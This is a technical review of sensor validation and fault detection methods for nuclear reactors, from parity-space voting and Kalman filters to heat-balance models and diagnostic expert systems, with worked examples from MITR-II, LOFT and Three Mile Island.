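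| Error bound (°C) | Drift that typically escapes (°C) | Chance that a healthy pair disagrees | Such disagreements per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 3.4% | 2,900 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.47% | 400 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.04% | 35 |

No operator would tolerate even the last of these false alarm rates. The remedy is a sequential test, which uses past samples as well as the present one. If the program raises an alarm only after three disagreements in a row, the 400 false alarms a day in the middle row fall to about one in four months, but detection takes two seconds longer. This calculation assumes that the noise in one second is independent of the noise in the next, which is not true when a disturbance in the plant lasts for a minute.

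Waiting longer averages out noise but does not reduce calibration errors, and the bounds have to allow for both. A sensor with a steady error inside the permitted range will therefore pass the check indefinitely.

*On-Line Fault Diagnosis in a Nuclear Reactor by Sequential Testing* (Ray, Desai and Deyst, 1983) demonstrated a sequential test in an operating reactor. The sorting into consistent and inconsistent subsets does not depend on which test the designer uses, according to *A redundancy management procedure for fault detection and isolation* (1986), so switching to a sequential test was easy.

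Ray and Phoha later developed a version that keeps a running probability of failure for each sensor. They tried it on four thermometers in the main steam pipe of a coal-fired power station, sampled every 15 seconds. A thermometer there lasted about a year, or two million samples, so the chance of failure between one sample and the next was about one in two million. Each new value of p then raises or lowers a sensor's running probability of failure, depending on whether a healthy or a failed sensor would be more likely to produce that value.

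For example, if each sample is ten times as likely to come from a biased sensor as from a healthy one, seven samples, taken in less than two minutes, turn odds of two million to one against a fault into five to one in favour. After a long healthy spell, though, the calculated probability of a fault could fall so low that a real fault would take far longer to raise it. Ray and Phoha therefore never let it fall below one in two million. When they added a false 4.5°F to 25 minutes of one thermometer's record, that thermometer's probability of failure rose sharply, while the other three thermometers' probabilities stayed small.

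The plant's staff agreed to accept about one false alarm per sensor per year. At that rate, a nuclear plant with 365 instrument channels would average about one false alarm a day.

A designer can also vary the bounds with the state of the plant. In Ray and colleagues' experiments, one of the reactor's power sensors measured radioactivity in the coolant leaving the core, so it registered a change in power only when the coolant reached it. The program widened that sensor's bound while power was changing and left the other power sensors' bounds unchanged. This prevents false alarms but weakens the check on that sensor while power is changing.

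According to Chow, a system that responds quickly to abrupt changes must in general be sensitive to noise, so the designer has to choose between fast response and low noise sensitivity. This choice complicates official approval. Hu and Seiler, writing about aircraft, argue that analytic redundancy will be accepted in safety-critical systems only if there are new ways to certify its effect on overall reliability.

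### One filter for each instrument

The pairwise rule needs no model of the plant if there are three real sensors. Robert Clark, an electrical engineer at the University of Washington, wanted to use fewer sensors by running a model alongside the plant. In a letter attached to Albrecht's report, he proposed feeding instrument signals into several state estimators, or observers, which are programs that calculate all the main variables of a system from a few measurements. The usual kind was the Kalman filter, which predicts the next reading from the model, compares it with the actual reading and moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement. The difference between the actual and predicted readings is called the residual.

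A dedicated observer is a filter assigned to a single instrument. Each filter separately estimates the state of the whole system, so a failed instrument makes one estimate differ from the rest. In *Detection of Sensor Failures in Nuclear Plants Using Analytic Redundancy*, Kitamura tried this on a simulated pressurized water reactor. One filter calculated the cold-leg temperature from the hot-leg temperature, and another calculated it from the steam pressure. When the simulated pressure sensor suddenly lost a fifth of its sensitivity, the two results diverged. Kitamura did not need a second sensor of either kind, but warned that the decision logic needs special care because the difference between the results changes with the type of failure. The model also had to be simplified. With five variables, the method looked fast enough to run every half-second.

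Clark and Campbell (1982), in *Instrument fault detection in a pressurized water reactor pressurizer*, used five filters to monitor five instruments on a simulated pressurizer. The filters promptly revealed both biased and noisy instruments during small fluctuations around the normal operating state. The size of the fluctuations matters because a pressurizer with its relief valve stuck open is far from its normal state, and Albrecht had cautioned that nearly all the published work concerned linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes. The engineers also tested a bank of filters on data recorded at LOFT, an experimental reactor in Idaho, in *Real-time instrument-failure detection in the LOFT pressurizer using functional redundancy* (1982).

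Ray and colleagues, arguing for their own method, objected that filters need more computing and are more sensitive to changes in the plant. The comparison is fair when all three readings come from real sensors. If one reading is calculated, the parity method also depends on a model, and the designer has to allow for the model's errors in the error bound.

### Likelihood ratios

A filter also gradually adjusts to a fault, which makes the fault harder to detect. Chow illustrates this with a vehicle whose velocity at each step should equal the previous velocity plus acceleration times elapsed time. If the velocity sensor develops a constant bias, a check that compares each velocity with the one before shows a discrepancy only when the bias first appears, because afterwards both readings contain the bias and it cancels. A check that calculates velocity from one early reading and the accelerations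 since then keeps showing the bias, but it also accumulates the accelerometer's noise. A Kalman filter is a compromise between these checks. It limits the noise, but the sign of the fault fades as the filter adjusts to the false readings.

The generalized likelihood ratio test uses the shape of this trace. Tylee (1981), in *Bias Identification in PWR Pressurizer Instrumentation Using the Generalized Likelihood-Ratio Technique*, first calculates how a bias of one unit, starting at a given moment, would show up in the filter's later residuals. Call this expected pattern G, the actual residuals r and their normal variance s. For one instrument, the best estimate of the bias is

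(sum of G × r / s) ÷ (sum of G² / s)

and the strength of the evidence for it is

(sum of G × r / s)² ÷ (sum of G² / s).

The program repeats this for every moment when the fault might have begun, takes the strongest result and raises an alarm if that result exceeds a threshold. A single calculation therefore gives the faulty instrument, the time the fault began and its size.

Tylee tested the method on a simulated LOFT pressurizer by adding half an inch to the level reading, normally about 42 inches, after 50 seconds. With a threshold of 75, the program detected the bias at 53 seconds, correctly identified its start time as 50 seconds and estimated its size as 0.54 inches. This result somewhat overstates the method's performance, because Tylee derived the filter's model from the same equations that produced the simulated data. A companion report, *Detection and identification of failures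 in PWR pressurizer instrumentation using generalized likelihood ratios* (1981), added data from an actual pressurizer. It also applied the test to distinguishing instrument failures from sudden changes in the pressurizer's own behaviour.

The list of possible starting times grows with every sample, so Tylee considered only those in the last ten seconds. The evidence therefore began to weaken ten seconds after the fault, even though the bias remained. A program of this kind must record the alarm when it first occurs. Unlike the pairwise rule, it also needs a description of each type of failure in advance.

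### Checks that withstand a wrong model

Any check that depends on a model will show some disagreement even when every sensor is healthy, because no model is exact. Suppose sensor B's reading should equal sensor A's multiplied by a factor that varies between 0.9 and 1.1 as equipment ages. The obvious check is to subtract one reading from the other. When A reads 50, the difference can be as large as 5 without a fault, so smaller faults may go unnoticed.

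Some relationships between readings are more dependable than others. Chow contrasts two ways of linking an aircraft's velocity to its acceleration. The first follows from the definition of acceleration and always holds, while the second depends on aerodynamic forces, which engineers know only from measurement and not very accurately. A designer should rely on the first as far as possible. Chow and Willsky, in *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems* (1984), turned this advice into a calculation. It finds the combination of readings with the smallest worst-case disagreement when all sensors are healthy, given the uncertainty in the model.

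Chow and colleagues note that this approach is difficult to calculate, does not readily rank the alternatives, and gives an answer that applies to only one operating state. In the example above, the harmless disagreement doubles when the first reading goes from 50 to 100. Their replacement starts from a finite list of models that represent the range of possible plants. For each model, they work out the patterns that healthy readings can form. They then use singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to find the combinations of readings that come closest to zero across the whole list. The method produces a complete set of checks ranked by robustness, and the engineer can do most of the work before the system goes into service.

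Even a very robust check is useless if a failed sensor hardly affects it. For a given failure, Chow and colleagues therefore also compare the size of each check with and without the fault. They derive a matrix from the two sets of models and count its negative eigenvalues. Each one corresponds to a check that responds more to the fault than to the errors in the model. If there are none, no fixed combination of those readings will reliably reveal that failure, and the designer needs another measurement.

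## How can a physical model replace a missing sensor?

Analytic redundancy can calculate its extra value from a law of physics, such as the conservation of energy, or from the known behaviour of equipment, such as the flow a pump delivers at a given speed. In their test on MITR-II, MIT's 5-megawatt research reactor, Ray and colleagues used the conservation of energy to calculate a quantity that had no sensor, the temperature difference between the coolant leaving the core and the coolant returning to it.

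### A heat balance as the third reading

MITR-II is smaller and cooler than a power station reactor. Its pumps drive about 143 kilograms of water per second through 27 fuel elements. The water enters at about 42°C and leaves at about 50°C. It then transfers its heat to a second water circuit, which releases the heat through cooling towers.

The reactor had four sensors for power and four for coolant flow, enough to isolate a fault in either. For temperature it had one sensor in the hot leg, one in the cold leg and a separate instrument that measured the difference directly. This gave the program two values for the difference, one measured and one calculated from the hot-leg and cold-leg readings. If the two disagreed, the program could detect a fault but could not identify which value to drop.

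A heat balance supplies a third value. Flowing water carries heat away at a rate Q equal to its mass flow F, times its specific heat C, times its rise in temperature ΔT. Rearranged for the temperature difference, with the reactor at 4.8 megawatts, this gives

ΔT = Q / (F × C) = 4,800 / (143 × 4.175) = 8.04°C

where the power is in kilowatts and the specific heat in kilojoules per kilogram per degree. The two measured values averaged 7.81 and 7.73°C, so this one-line calculation comes out 0.2 to 0.3°C too high.

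The simple balance passes the pairwise test, because with error bounds of 0.3 to 0.5°C the test tolerates a gap of at least 0.6°C between any two temperature differences. However, the balance is more sensitive to low readings than to high ones. With bounds of 0.4°C, a sensor that should read 7.73°C conflicts with the calculated 8.04°C if it reads below 7.24°C, an error of about 0.5°C. A high reading conflicts only above 8.84°C, an error of 1.1°C.

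Errors in the inputs also affect the result. The widest error bounds in the experiment were 0.25 megawatts for power and 2 kilograms a second for flow. A power error of that size changes the calculated temperature difference by 0.42°C, and a flow error of that size changes it by 0.11°C. The program therefore validated power and flow first, each from its own four sensors, and passed only the resulting estimates to the model, so that one broken flow meter could not distort the calculated temperature and make two working temperature sensors look wrong.

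### What the full model adds

Ray and colleagues' full model gave a temperature difference of 7.735°C, almost exactly what the sensors measured. At that difference, the coolant delivers 4.62 megawatts to the heat exchangers, 0.18 megawatts less than the reactor produces. The model accounts for heat that leaves by other routes. In the model, 1.2 percent of the power goes straight into the reflector, the heavy water around the core that returns escaping neutrons. The coolant also loses heat to the shield, a thick layer of graphite and concrete.

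The heat lost to the shield changed over the week because the reactor shut down every weekend, and the shield cooled and then took days to warm up again. In the published model, 14.78 kilowatts flow from coolant to shield for each degree the coolant is hotter than the shield. If the coolant averages 46°C and the shield starts the week at 30°C, the shield absorbs about 236 kilowatts, which lowers the temperature difference by 0.4°C. Once the shield has settled near 42°C, the effect is only 0.1°C. A heat balance that assumes a fixed loss would therefore drift by 0.3°C between Monday and Friday even if every sensor worked correctly.

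Power changes cause larger and much faster errors. If power rises from 4.0 to 4.8 megawatts within a few seconds, the value calculated from the simple balance jumps by 1.3°C at once. The sensors, which are beside the heat exchangers, respond later because the extra heat must first warm the water and travel along the pipes. For a while, the two measured values agree but differ from the calculated one by more than 0.8°C. The program would reject the calculation and warn of a possible common-mode failure even though nothing had failed. The full model includes the heat stored in the water and the delay in the pipes, with time constants of 21 seconds on the way out and 17 seconds on the way back.

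The model also simplifies the physics to save computing time. It treats the delay as a gradual response, whereas water in a real pipe arrives all at once. As a result, the model and the sensors disagreed slightly when the engineers first moved the control blades to change the power, but matched closely afterwards. The model uses one temperature for both the fuel and the water around it. That is reasonable at MITR-II, where the fuel plates were less than 8°C hotter than the coolant, and a more detailed version with separate temperatures gave much the same results. Ray and colleagues warn that using one temperature may not be valid for a commercial reactor, whose fuel is far hotter than its coolant.

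The close match at steady power is weaker evidence for the model because it comes partly from fitting. The engineers had obtained the heat-transfer coefficients from steady readings on the same reactor and had adjusted other constants to fit its behaviour during changes of power. If a temperature sensor had been half a degree out while they collected the data, the fitted model could have reproduced the error, and the program would later have classified the biased sensor as healthy.

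The program needed about 20 kilobytes of memory and less than 130 milliseconds for each round of checks, so it could run between one and five times a second on a laboratory minicomputer.

### Months on a running reactor

The program ran for several months with practically no false alarms. During this time one of the four flow sensors had a sudden, large failure, the only failure that occurred naturally. The program isolated the sensor immediately and went on estimating the flow from the other three. The heat balance played no part in detecting the failure, because the three working sensors were enough to show that the fourth was wrong.

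The evidence for the model comes from faults that the engineers deliberately introduced while the reactor was operating, with permission from its safety committee.

| Test | What the engineers did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Bad calibration | Raised the scale factor of one temperature-difference sensor until its error modestly exceeded the bound | The program isolated it as reading high within a few samples |
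| Drift | Added a steadily growing error to one measurement at a time | An alarm once the drift exceeded the bound, generally sooner for faster drifts |
| Noise | Added random noise to several measurements | More alarms as the noise grew |
| Disconnection | Unplugged sensors from the computer one at a time | Immediate isolation |
| Common-mode drift | Gave both temperature-difference sensors the same drift | The program isolated the calculated value |
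| Open port | Opened a port through the reflector | An alarm on one neutron detector |

The calibration test is the clearest success for analytic redundancy. The calculated value agreed with the healthy sensor and so identified the faulty one. Ray and colleagues report similar success with faulty calibration of the power and flow sensors, where the program had more direct measurements to compare.

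All the deliberate sensor faults were larger than the error bounds, so these tests could not show how much harm smaller errors might do. Ray and colleagues also describe typical cases without reporting how many faults they tried or how long each alarm took. "Practically no false alarms" is hard to turn into a rate, but almost none over several months compares well with the hundreds a day that a test of single samples can produce.

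Experimenters use the port to let radiation out of the reactor. Opening it changes the pattern of neutrons around the core, so the usual calibration of one detector no longer applies. That detector then gives a different power reading from the others, even though no instrument is broken. The program dropped it and estimated the power from the rest. The program's alarm could also alert an operator that someone might have opened the port by mistake. If a maintenance crew mistook the alarm for a sensor fault, they would recalibrate a good detector and hide the change in the plant.

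In later work on the same reactor, described in *Implementation and Testing of a Microcomputer-Based Fault Detection System* (1985), engineers moved the checks to an inexpensive 8-bit microcomputer that could compare up to eight measurements of one quantity. *Digital control of power transients in a nuclear reactor* describes a system for the same reactor that combined fault diagnosis with direct control, for power changes between 20 and 80 percent of the licensed limit. A bad estimate could now do more harm, because the computer could act on it before anyone had looked at the screen.

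### When the majority is wrong

For the common-mode test, the engineers gave both temperature-difference sensors an identical drift. Because the sensors still agreed with each other as they slowly diverged from the calculated value, the program eventually isolated the calculated value, even though it was correct and both sensors were wrong.

If the drift is upward and every error bound is 0.4°C, the program accepts all three values until the two faulty sensors reach about 8.54°C, which is 0.8°C above the calculated 7.735°C. Just before that point, its estimate is the average of the three, about 8.27°C. The program then rejects the calculated value and averages only the faulty sensors, which raises the estimate to 8.54°C. The fault check has made the estimate worse, and any downstream diagnostic aid receives it as validated data.

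After the program made its choice, Ray and colleagues still thought either the calculation or the pair of sensors could be wrong. An inspection of all the sensor readings then revealed the common-mode failure. The inspection was easier than it would be for a crew, because the people running the test had introduced the fault themselves.

Conservation of energy gives some help in such a case. If the measured difference rises to 8.9°C at the normal flow, the coolant appears to carry 5.3 megawatts away from a reactor that produces 4.8. That cannot continue in steady operation, so the temperature, power or flow readings must be wrong. Four power sensors and four flow sensors support the calculation, although it counts as only one vote. A downward drift is harder to judge. At 6.6°C the coolant appears to carry only 3.9 megawatts, but the missing heat could in principle be escaping somewhere in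 the plant. The model's equations could also be wrong, and the eight sensors do not test them.

Agreement among sensors is good evidence only if they can fail independently. When hydrogen burned in the reactor building at Three Mile Island, all 16 temperature sensors there wrongly recorded a peak below 200°F (93°C). *Data Integrity Review of Three Mile Island Unit 2* (Jacoby, Nelson and colleagues, 1983) compared these readings with a temperature calculated from the building's pressure, which peaked at 28 psi above normal air pressure. In a sealed building, the absolute temperature of the air rises in proportion to its absolute pressure, as long as the amount of gas stays about the same. The absolute pressure rose from about 15 to 43 psi, a factor of 2.9. Air that started at 120°F, or 580 Fahrenheit degrees above absolute zero, would therefore reach about 1,680 degrees above absolute zero,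 or roughly 1,200°F (650°C).

Scorched paper in the building showed that the air had passed 450°F, so the 16 sensors were wrong about the peak, although they had not broken. Rempe and Knudson (2014), in *Qualification of Daiichi Units 1, 2, and 3 Data*, explain that all of them fed one recorder, which printed one temperature every 15 seconds and took six minutes to go through its 24 channels. The burn ended much sooner, and according to Jacoby and colleagues, the air had cooled to between 220 and 240°F within two minutes. The pressure readings had better support, because recorders, pressure switches and transmitters on the steam generators broadly agreed on the peak. The specialists who later assembled an official record of the accident accepted the pressure data and used the temperatures only in modified form, whereas a program that counted votes would have favored the temperatures by 16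 to 1.

One alternative to counting votes is to weigh the possible explanations by probability. *An evaluation of the use of signal validation techniques*, a study for the US industry's Electric Power Research Institute, applied this to the water-level instruments of boiling water reactors, where a shared fault could make every level sensor read wrong at once. Its method uses Bayes' rule for updating probabilities to combine evidence from other kinds of measurement with information about the plant's condition.

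The MIT test can illustrate such a calculation, using invented numbers. Suppose an error in the model or its inputs has a 1 in 100 chance of causing the disagreement, and an identical failure of both sensors has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The odds are then 10 to 1 that the model or its inputs are wrong, and the vote looks sensible. Now suppose an engineer measures the heat arriving in the secondary water circuit and finds that it matches the calculated value. If such a match is 50 times as likely when the sensors are at fault as when the model or its inputs are, the odds become 5 to 1 that the sensors have failed together.

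The study concluded that a properly implemented system of this kind could essentially eliminate the safety concern about the level instruments. That is a strong conclusion for a method whose results depend on the probabilities it is given. Few plants have good figures for failures common to several sensors, because such failures are rare. The method does at least require evidence from outside the group of sensors that may have failed.

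Automatic recalibration can remove the disagreement. Ray and Phoha (2000), in *Calibration and estimation of redundant signals*, point out that values drift apart over time even when nothing has failed, because amplifiers age and plant characteristics such as heat-transfer coefficients change. Without recalibration, a program eventually rejects good values. Ray and Phoha's program continuously corrects each value against the others and gives less weight to one that strays. This works well when a single sensor drifts, but if two drift together, the program starts adjusting the correct calculation towards them. Ray and Phoha recommend limiting the size of each correction, which would eventually raise an alarm, though the largest correction may be to the correct value.

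### Small models for a steam generator

A single model of a whole power station would be slow to run and hard to keep accurate. *On-Line Power Plant Signal Validation Technique Utilizing Parity-Space Representation and Analytic Redundancy* (Meijer, Pasquenza and colleagues, 1981) covers only the steam generator and feedwater system of a pressurized water reactor. The manufacturer Combustion Engineering and the Draper Laboratory did the work for the Electric Power Research Institute.

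Meijer and colleagues used a collection of small models, each covering equipment that is physically close together. The inputs to each model are estimates that the program has already validated. The mass balance between feedwater and steam, extended to a changing water level, illustrates the principle:

feedwater flow = steam flow + rate at which the stored water increases.

Suppose two feedwater meters read 500 and 460 kilograms a second. The validated steam flow is 480, and the water level is rising at a rate that corresponds to 20 kilograms a second of added water. The calculated feedwater flow is then 480 + 20 = 500, so the meter reading 460 is probably faulty.

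The validated figure of 500 can then be used in a model of the feedwater valve, which relates the flow to the valve's opening and the pressure drop across it. If that relationship doesn't hold even though all the inputs have passed their own checks, the valve itself may be faulty. Local models can therefore help identify faulty components as well as faulty sensors, which Meijer and colleagues thought would be extremely useful for disturbance analysis. A designer can also add one part of the plant at a time and run the models on separate processors.

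The drawback is that each check depends on the ones before it. If all the steam-flow sensors read 10 percent low together and pass their check, the next model calculates too little feedwater and may flag a working meter as faulty. By contrast, *Methodology for validation of safety parameters and fault detection and isolation* validates the main temperatures and the power of a liquid-metal-cooled breeder reactor with information from instruments across the whole plant. Distant instruments can reveal an error that has spread through a group of neighbouring ones, but the calculation then depends on more of the plant behaving as modelled.

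In computer simulations, Meijer and colleagues' program correctly isolated various sensor failures, both in steady operation and while conditions were changing. In *A Signal Validation Methodology for Nuclear Power Plants* (1982), Deckert, Fisher and colleagues applied the same approach to a typical plant's steam generator and feedwater system, adding realistic noise to the simulated sensors. Their program also isolated the faults they introduced, and they say it has an "inherent capability" to isolate common-mode failures and failures of plant components.

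A simulated plant follows the equations its programmers wrote, so these results test the logic of fault isolation more than the accuracy of the models. Real steam generators are hard to model. When the turbine suddenly takes more steam, the pressure drops and the bubbles in the boiling water expand. The water level then rises for a time even though the generator holds less water, and the mass balance above would overestimate the feedwater flow unless it allowed for the bubbles.

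Instruments, too, can be accurate only under some conditions. Analysts comparing the steam-generator levels recorded at Three Mile Island found that one transmitter read too low while the generator was producing steam. According to Rempe and Knudson, it had been installed incorrectly. If a program had been tuned on data from a quiet plant, that data might not have included the error.

### Models in an accident

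The test at MITR-II is stronger evidence than the simulations because it used a real reactor with real noise. The engineers varied the power but kept the flow constant and never let the coolant boil, so the test did not cover the loss of flow or boiling that may occur in an accident at a power station.

The heat balance divides by the flow, so an error of 2 kilograms a second hardly matters when the flow is 143. If the pumps stopped and the flow fell to 7 kilograms a second while the shut-down core still gave off 0.1 megawatts, the calculated temperature difference would be 3.4°C. With the same flow error, the correct value could be 4.8°C (at a true flow of 5) or 2.7°C (at 9). The error bound on the calculated value would have to grow to more than a degree to cover the flow error alone.

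Power is also hard to determine. The model estimates heat from neutron detector readings, assuming that heat from radioactive decay rises and falls with heat from fission. After a shutdown, fission almost stops within minutes, but decay still produces roughly 1 percent of full power two hours later. Neutron detectors barely register this decay heat, which was enough to destroy the core at Three Mile Island.

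Boiling also upsets the balance, because water absorbs a great deal of heat as it turns to steam without getting any hotter. At a pressure of 1,000 psi, boiling off 1 percent of the water takes as much heat as warming all of it by nearly 3°C, so a model that assumes liquid water predicts too large a temperature rise. Boiling can distort the flow measurement too. MITR-II's program calculated flow from the pressure drop across a restriction in the pipe, assuming constant water density. If bubbles halve the average density, that calculation overstates the mass flow by about 40 percent. The balance among the power, flow and temperature sensors could therefore fail even when all of them are working electrically.

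Energy is still conserved in an accident, but the model fails because it includes only a few of the places the energy can go. A model of a commercial reactor must include more of them even in normal operation, because the hot fuel stores heat that continues to enter the coolant after the power drops.

Some physical relationships become useful only in an accident. When researchers reconstructed the pressure in the Three Mile Island reactor, they had an accurate transmitter that covered only pressures above 1,700 psi and a paper chart with an uncertainty of about 40 psi. Rempe and Knudson report that, for the period from 6 to 100 minutes, the best source was a calculation based on the temperature of the hot leg, with an uncertainty of 16 psi. This calculation was possible because a mixture of water and steam at a given temperature can exist at only one pressure.

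Before the accident, the same calculation would have been badly wrong. The plant normally ran at about 2,150 psi to prevent boiling. If the hot leg was at 600°F, the calculation would have given about 1,530 psi, the pressure at which water boils at that temperature. After 100 minutes, when the operators had switched off the last pumps and the mixture had stopped flowing around the circuit, the researchers went back to the chart. They knew when to make these changes because, years later, they could use computer simulations and the neutron detector readings to work out when the coolant was boiling. A validator working during the accident would have had to work this out from the same readings it was supposed to check.

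A test by the German company GRS came closer to these conditions. *On-Line Test of Signal Validation Software on the LOBI-MOD2 Facility* (Prock, Ohlmer and Labeit, 1992) describes a program that ran on a personal computer connected to an experimental plant in Ispra, Italy, built to study abnormal behaviour in water-cooled reactors. In November 1990, during an experiment in which the plant lost its feedwater, the engineers falsified signals from one of its two steam generators by adding electrical resistances. The program had to distinguish those false signals from large, real changes in the steam generator, which was not necessary with the steady flow at MIT. The experiment still followed a planned sequence of events, for which a model can be prepared in advance.

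A more modest safeguard is to attach conditions to each calculated value. The program could use the heat balance only while the flow is above some minimum and the coolant is well below its boiling point. It could also widen the error bound during rapid changes, as Ray and colleagues did for one of their power sensors. The measurements used to check these conditions need validation first. Once the program stops using the calculated temperature difference, it has only two values left and can no longer isolate a fault.

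## Can a diagnostic program question its own data?

A heat balance holds only in the plant state it was written for, and identifying that state is the job of the diagnosis. In *Data Validation During Diagnosis, A Step Beyond Traditional Sensor Validation*, Chandrasekaran and Punch (1987) of Ohio State University proposed using a partly finished diagnosis to check the readings. They observed that experienced people often diagnose a fault correctly even when some of their data are wrong or missing. When most of the evidence points to one fault, an operator notices a reading that doesn't fit and checks it. Chandrasekaran and Punch wanted a program to do the same, to supplement redundant sensors, which they considered useful but expensive and still open to common-mode failures in a severe malfunction.

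### Expectations from a partial diagnosis

Their example is a closed vessel in which some process produces heat and pressure. A cooling system removes the heat, and a relief system limits the pressure. The program has these readings:

| Measurement | Reading |
|---|---|
| Temperature | High |
| Pressure | Normal |
| Condenser and cooling water | Normal |
| Relief valve | Sensors indicate a malfunction |
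| Relief valve controls | Normal |

The high temperature in the example has two possible causes. Either the cooling system has failed, or the relief system has failed and the added heat has overwhelmed a working cooling system. All the cooling readings are normal, so the relief system is the more likely cause. But a relief system failure should also raise the pressure, and the pressure reading isn't high. Chandrasekaran and Punch conclude that the relief system has failed and the pressure sensor is wrong.

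Their program arrives at this answer through a hierarchy of malfunctions. "System failure" is at the top, with "pressure system failure" and "cooling system failure" below it. Pressure system failure is divided into failures of the relief valve and of its controls, and cooling system failure into failures of the condenser and of the feed system. Each malfunction, or node, has a table of questions about the data, such as whether the temperature alarm is on. The program compares the answers with the rows of the table from the top down, and the first row that matches gives the node a confidence from −3 (ruled out) to +3 (confirmed). The program examines the nodes below if the confidence is high and skips them if the node is ruled out.

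To catch bad readings, Chandrasekaran and Punch added a column to the table, so that a row can name a reading that should have been different as well as give a confidence. In the example, the row for "relief valve faulty, pressure normal" still supports a pressure system failure, but it adds the pressure reading to a list of questionable data. If a reading is vital to the diagnosis, the row can give a low confidence and still list the reading. Nodes further down can start with more assumptions. The program considers a relief valve failure only after it has established a pressure system failure, so the relief valve node can assume that pressure should be high.

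After one pass through the hierarchy, the program tries to resolve each questionable reading and corrects its database. It then goes through the hierarchy again, because a bad value may have led to a wrong diagnosis. It repeats this cycle until no reading is questionable or the user is satisfied with the answer. In the 1987 version, the program tried to resolve a reading by running extra hardware checks on that type of sensor. If these didn't resolve the conflict, it showed the conflict to the operator and listed every node that had used the reading.

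Writing a row for every combination of faults and bad sensors would be impractical. Chandrasekaran and Punch answer that each table needs only a few readings, and that the expert has to include only the combinations that seem reasonable or necessary. This keeps the work manageable, but the program can flag only the mismatches that the expert foresaw.

Chandrasekaran and Punch don't consider another explanation for their example. If the temperature sensor and the relief valve's sensors are both wrong, every reading in the table is explained without any fault in the vessel. The normal pressure supports this explanation, since the pressure of a gas in a closed vessel rises with its temperature, a relationship that they mention as a conventional way to check a sensor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the relief system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having failed and that each false reading has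 a 1 in 100 chance. A failed relief system with a false pressure reading then has a probability of 1 in 100,000, while two false readings in a healthy plant have a probability of 1 in 10,000. A scale from −3 to +3 can't express this comparison, because it measures how well a pattern fits, not how often each fault occurs. The program is also unlikely to suspect the temperature reading, because it used that reading to establish "system failure".

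### Two false valve positions

Hashemi, Hajek and Miller, nuclear engineers at Ohio State, built a program of this kind for a simplified boiling water reactor modelled on the Perry plant near Cleveland. In *An expert system for sensor data validation and malfunction detection*, they describe first running the data through conventional checks, such as comparing readings from like sensors, and then using the expert system to look for subtler faults.

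The program went on to the nodes below if the confidence was +2 or +3 and set them aside if it was −2 or −3. Between −1 and +1, it went further only if more data arrived or nothing else gave a firm conclusion. An asterisk marked any confidence that came from a table row with a suspicious reading. The table for an open relief valve, for example, combined the valve's position indication with the temperature, trend and level of the suppression pool, the water into which the relief valves discharge steam. If the indication was "closed" but the pool was hot, warming and unusually full, the program still gave an open valve a confidence of 3* and treated the position indication as suspect.

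The asterisk did not prove that a sensor had failed, because the expectation could be out of date. A large break in the coolant system should lower the water level in the reactor vessel, but only until the emergency pumps begin to refill it. The program therefore needed evidence from elsewhere in the plant before it could reject a reading.

In the worked case, the main steam isolation valves, which can shut the pipes from the reactor to the turbine, close by accident. Pressure builds up, the relief valves open to limit it, and one of them sticks open. Both position indications have failed and stay as they were before the event, so they show the isolation valves open and the relief valves closed. The first run gave these results:

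| Malfunction | Confidence | Part of the scenario? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of coolant | 0* | Yes, through the stuck relief valve |
| Isolation valves closed | 0* | Yes |
| Turbine control valve in the wrong position | 3* | No |

The program gave its highest confidence to the only one of the three malfunctions that had not happened. Hashemi, Hajek and Miller attribute this error to the weak indication that the isolation valves had closed. The error makes physical sense because something had stopped the steam, and if the isolation valves were open, the obstruction had to be further along the pipe, at the turbine. An operator who acted on this result would have gone to the wrong valve, and the asterisk was the only warning.

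The program then looked for other evidence about the two indications. For the relief valve, it used the temperature of the pool near the valve's discharge and the pressure in the discharge pipe, a measurement specific to Perry. For the isolation valves, it used steam flow, reactor pressure and the turbine's electrical output. Electrical output alone could not have confirmed that the isolation valves were closed, because it also falls when the turbine valves close. Steam flow helps more because boiling water reactors usually have a bypass that takes steam to the condenser when the turbine valves close, so some steam keeps flowing through the main pipes unless the isolation valves are shut.

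This evidence contradicted both position indications. The program replaced them with corrected values, ran again, and diagnosed the true state of the plant with no asterisks left. So it could abandon a diagnosis it had rated as definite, provided the independent measurements were correct.

### A sensor as one more component

The Ohio State program depended on rows that an expert had written in advance. *Diagnosis and Sensor Validation through Knowledge of Structure and Function* (Scarl, Jamieson and Delaune, 1987) describes a program that instead used a model of how the equipment was connected (its structure) and how each part turned its inputs into outputs (its function). Their earlier paper, *A Fault Detection and Isolation Method Applied to Liquid Oxygen Loading* (1985), covered such diagnosis for the Space Shuttle's propellant system.

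The model predicts every sensor reading from the commands sent to the equipment. When a reading differs from its prediction, the program works backwards through the model and lists every part that could have caused the difference, including the sensor itself. For each part on the list, it then calculates what the other sensors should read if that part is faulty, and removes the part if their actual readings are different.

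Suppose a computer orders a valve to open and let liquid into a tank, but the flow meter reads zero. The tank's level should stay the same if the valve has stuck shut, but rise if the meter has failed. The level is rising, so the program rules out the valve and keeps the meter as a possible cause. It does this without a rule written specifically for broken flow meters. Scarl and colleagues concluded that, for a useful class of systems, a faulty sensor is no harder to diagnose than any other faulty part.

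In *Diagnostic Tolerance for Missing Sensor Data*, Scarl counts the rules saved by using a model. With four identical sensors on one quantity, a rule-based program needs one rule to establish that all four agree, four to find the odd one out, and another 43 to keep working with every combination of sensors that may already have failed, for a total of 48. The model needs four short descriptions, one per sensor. The contrast is partly due to comparing the model with a rule-based program, since the numerical consistency checks of parity space also handle any number of like sensors with one procedure.

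Once Scarl's program identifies a failed sensor, it leaves that sensor's reading out of all further tests, whereas the Ohio State program replaced the reading with a new value. Omitting the reading may leave more possible causes, but the program will not rule out the true cause because of an invented value.

All this requires a correct model. Scarl notes that a discrepancy can mean an equipment fault or a model error, but assumes that the model is accurate. That is a large assumption for a reactor whose coolant has begun to boil.

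### When the diagnosis chooses its evidence

A program that discards readings that contradict its diagnosis will rate that diagnosis as more likely, whether or not it is right. Suppose a diagnosis starts at even odds. Two readings are each four times as likely if the diagnosis is right as if it is wrong, and a third is eight times as likely if it is wrong as if it is right. The three readings together give odds of 4 × 4 ÷ 8, or 2 to 1 in favour. If the program discards the third reading, the odds rise to 16 to 1. If it replaces that reading with the value the diagnosis predicts, and counts this as equally strong support, the odds rise to 128 to 1, even though the replacement adds no information about the plant.

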